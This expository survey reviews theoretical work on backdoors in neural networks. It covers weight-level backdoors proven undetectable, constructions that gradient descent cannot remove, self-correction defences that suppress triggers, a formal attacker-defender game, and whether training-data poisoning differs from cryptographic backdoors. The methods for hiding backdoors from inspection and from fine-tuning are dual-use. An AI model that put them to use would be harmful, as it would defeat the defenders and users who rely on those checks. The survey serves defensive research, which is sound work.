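The result closest to models in use concerns image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained network, such as a vision transformer, and change only its final fully connected layers. They add a weak signal along a random sparse direction to a few columns of each layer's weight matrix, then cover it with random noise. Detecting the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more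 along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries. On a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

This backdoor is compact, like the directions that NEEDLE removes, but a defender can't find it from the weights alone. The proof doesn't apply to a defender who already knows the trigger and can compare activations with and without it.

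Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be impossible to detect reliably, even for a defender with unlimited computing power. Their proof covers deep networks whose inputs are whole numbers, whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer has a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the backdoored and honest models differ in distribution by about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so with enough compression no test can reliably tell them apart.

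Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing the secret vector, so the backdoored network has no extra part for a local edit to remove.

### Backdoors that gradient descent can't change

A defender can retrain a model without first detecting a backdoor, so an undetectable backdoor might still be removed by retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved separately that any network made of on-off units can be turned into another that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes.

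The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. If all three copies output 1, changing one weight can switch at most one of them to 0, and the majority is still 1. The voting unit's weights also have enough margin that a small change to any of them has no effect. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight slightly by itself, so every entry is zero and training does not change the weights.

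This holds for any number of steps and any loss calculated from the network's outputs. It would also expose the attacker, because the defender would see that fine-tuning taught the model nothing. The proof doesn't cover methods that change many weights without using this gradient, such as adding random noise to all of them.

The signature backdoor is a more realistic threat because the rest of the network can still learn. The checker's final unit is off on every input the defender can produce. If that unit is a ReLU or an on-off unit, the gradient for the weights inside the checker is zero, as it is for the weights of any neuron that is inactive on clean data. In this case, cryptography also prevents the defender from finding data that would activate the unit.

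Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can also survive gradient descent. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some setups, but not reliably.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The defence is based on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s for getting right answers out of a program that is wrong on a few inputs. The defender runs the program on random inputs related to the one of interest and works out the right answer from the outputs.

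The standard of security is that the final answers should be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The suspect model must be accurate on random inputs, and the defender can check this accuracy. The defender must also know something about the task, for example that the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region.

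Suppose that the correct answer is 10x₁ + 5x₂, and the defender wants it at x* = (0.2, 0.1), where it is 2.5. The attacker has made the model output 100 there. The defender picks a random point x and a second point x′ on the line from x* through x. If r and r′ are their distances from x*, and f is the suspect model, the estimate is

(1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), where λ = r / (r − r′)

This extends the line through the two answers back to x*. For x = (0.5, 0.5) and x′ = (0.35, 0.3), the distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so λ is 2. The model's answers are 7.5 and 5, so the estimate is −7.5 + 10 = 2.5. This is the correct answer, and the defender found it without querying the model at x*.

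The method draws two points, each evenly distributed over all allowed inputs, so the attacker can't steer them towards corrupted ones. A point will still sometimes land on a corrupted input. If the model's output at x′ were 100, for example, the estimate would be 192.5. The defender therefore repeats the procedure and takes the median. If the model is inaccurate on at most 1% of inputs, the chance of a bad estimate is provably at most 32%, so with enough repetitions the median is almost certainly good.

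This method amplifies small errors. If the model had answered 7.4 and 5.1, the estimate would have been 2.8, so two errors of 0.1 would have become one of 0.3. With many input variables, random points tend to lie at similar distances from x*, which makes λ large. To guarantee a final error of at most δ with n variables, the model's ordinary errors must be at most δ/(20n). For 1,000 variables and a final error of at most 1, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on at least 99% of inputs. A refined version, which uses correctly labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the labels is harmless, reduces the error growth from about n to about n^0.9.

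For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the defender fits a curve through d + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. For a quadratic rule in 1,000 variables, this factor is about 16 million, ignoring constants.

These methods don't change the weights, so the backdoor stays in the model, but an attacker can't use it as long as every question goes through the procedure. By the definitions used here, this is suppression, though with a mathematical guarantee.

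For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Every function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs in some group are "yes". Suppose every parity in the correct function has a weight with an absolute value of at least τ. If the suspect model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², its parity weights differ from the correct ones by at most τ/3. An existing algorithm can then query the model and list exactly the parities in the correct function. The defender re-estimates their weights from correctly labelled examples.

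The list is almost certain to be the same whatever backdoor the attacker chose, so the new model contains no trace of that backdoor. This erasure sacrifices little accuracy, since the new model's error need only be slightly above the limit for the suspect model's error. The method covers shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the task, cleaning a model through queries can't in general take fewer resources than training a new one. The proven guarantees for cleaning don't extend to the language models that defenders want to repair, because a chatbot's correct answers don't follow a linear rule and its prompts aren't evenly distributed. Training against unknown triggers has the same aim but no such guarantee.

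### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x* but disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
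4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win almost every time. The defender sees the function's full description, including the weights if the function is a neural network.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it, because otherwise the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles. Suppose every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger x* could choose an f that answers "yes" to x* and an f* that answers "yes" to some other input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the input that came with it would almost always be one the function answers "no" to, so the defender couldn't tell which function was the original.

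With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The sample will probably miss the few altered inputs. The defender repeats this many times, then compares the majority prediction with the suspect function's answer. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and gives about a 1.5% chance of losing.

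That strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The reverse isn't always true. Christiano and colleagues constructed a somewhat artificial class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, using a model of computation in which programs can consult a random function.

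Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf deep in the honest tree or the backdoored one, and random inputs rarely reach deep leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a depth of 30 or more. So the defender can follow the input through the tree once and reject it if it ends too deep. Like local editing, this defence relies on how the function computes its answer.

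Inspection of this kind can also fail. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor that affects only one input, even though every gate receives every combination of its input values at least one-eighth of the time. A defender looking for idle parts, as in *Fine-Pruning*, would find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition that triggers the backdoor.

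If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. An attacker can change a circuit's answer to one input and scramble the circuit so that the change leaves no recognisable sign. Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so no efficient method is guaranteed to recognise triggers in every possible network.

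### Why poisoned models may be easier

These proofs rule out any general guarantee of finding a backdoor by inspecting a model, but the attackers in them choose the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who slips poisoned documents into a training set controls neither. Ordinary training determines where in the model the backdoor ends up, and it is not designed to hide the backdoor.

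Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought in 2022 that poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing defences could pick up its statistical traces. Choudhary and colleagues likewise cite evidence that poisoning can leave separable signatures in a model's activations. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of backdoor in its title. So when current tools fail to reveal a poisoned model's trigger, the cause may be the limits of those tools rather than a mathematical barrier.

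How much a defender can expect from inspection therefore depends on where the model came from. A company that downloads a model from a stranger can't rule out a deliberately hidden backdoor, however carefully it examines the weights. A company that trained its own model on contaminated data faces a weaker attacker and has more information. Christiano and colleagues note that even their scrambled backdoor would be easy to detect with the original key used to build it, and suggest studying defenders who know how a model was made. Training data and saved earlier versions of the model could give a company some of that knowledge, though nobody has proved how much it would help.
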